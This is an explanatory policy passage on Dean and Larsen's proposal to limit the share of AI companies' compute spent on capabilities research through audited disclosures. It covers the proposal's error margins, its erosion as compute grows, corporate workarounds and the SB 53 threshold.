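In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing that it may use to make models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, who started it, and the code and data involved. It would sort the jobs into categories, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and have an outside auditor check them.

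In one illustration, a company without a limit uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. Under the limit, that share falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. The company keeps its chips and its income but develops new models more slowly.

Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable, including post-training. Their definition covers experiments, data generation, training and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Companies would also report customer conversations that they later use for training. Teacher models and failed experiments would therefore count, which they don't under the EU guidelines. Anthropic has also proposed publishing its compute allocation, with independent evaluators inside the company monitoring the figures.

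The audit could still miss cheap gains, because it measures the chips used and not the improvement they produce. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the hidden amount could be large. Six per cent of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $590 million. That would pay for R1's training runs 2,000 times over, or for the $24 million software engineering run in the earlier example 24 times.

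A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research also weakens as the company grows. Cutting that share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces the compute for this research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute quadrupled each year, the rate one estimate gives for Anthropic's spending, the research would have as much compute as before the cut within about ten months. A lasting slowdown would also need a limit on the amount of compute.

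Companies could also avoid the audit by using outside computing or classifying the work as something else. Dean and Larsen consider these among the most worrying ways around it, since neither requires an outright lie. They would start by putting the disclosures into the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, so that a company could face penalties for misreporting. But SB 53 requires a framework only from a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Unless California changes that condition, a laboratory that stayed below the threshold would have no framework to put the disclosures in.
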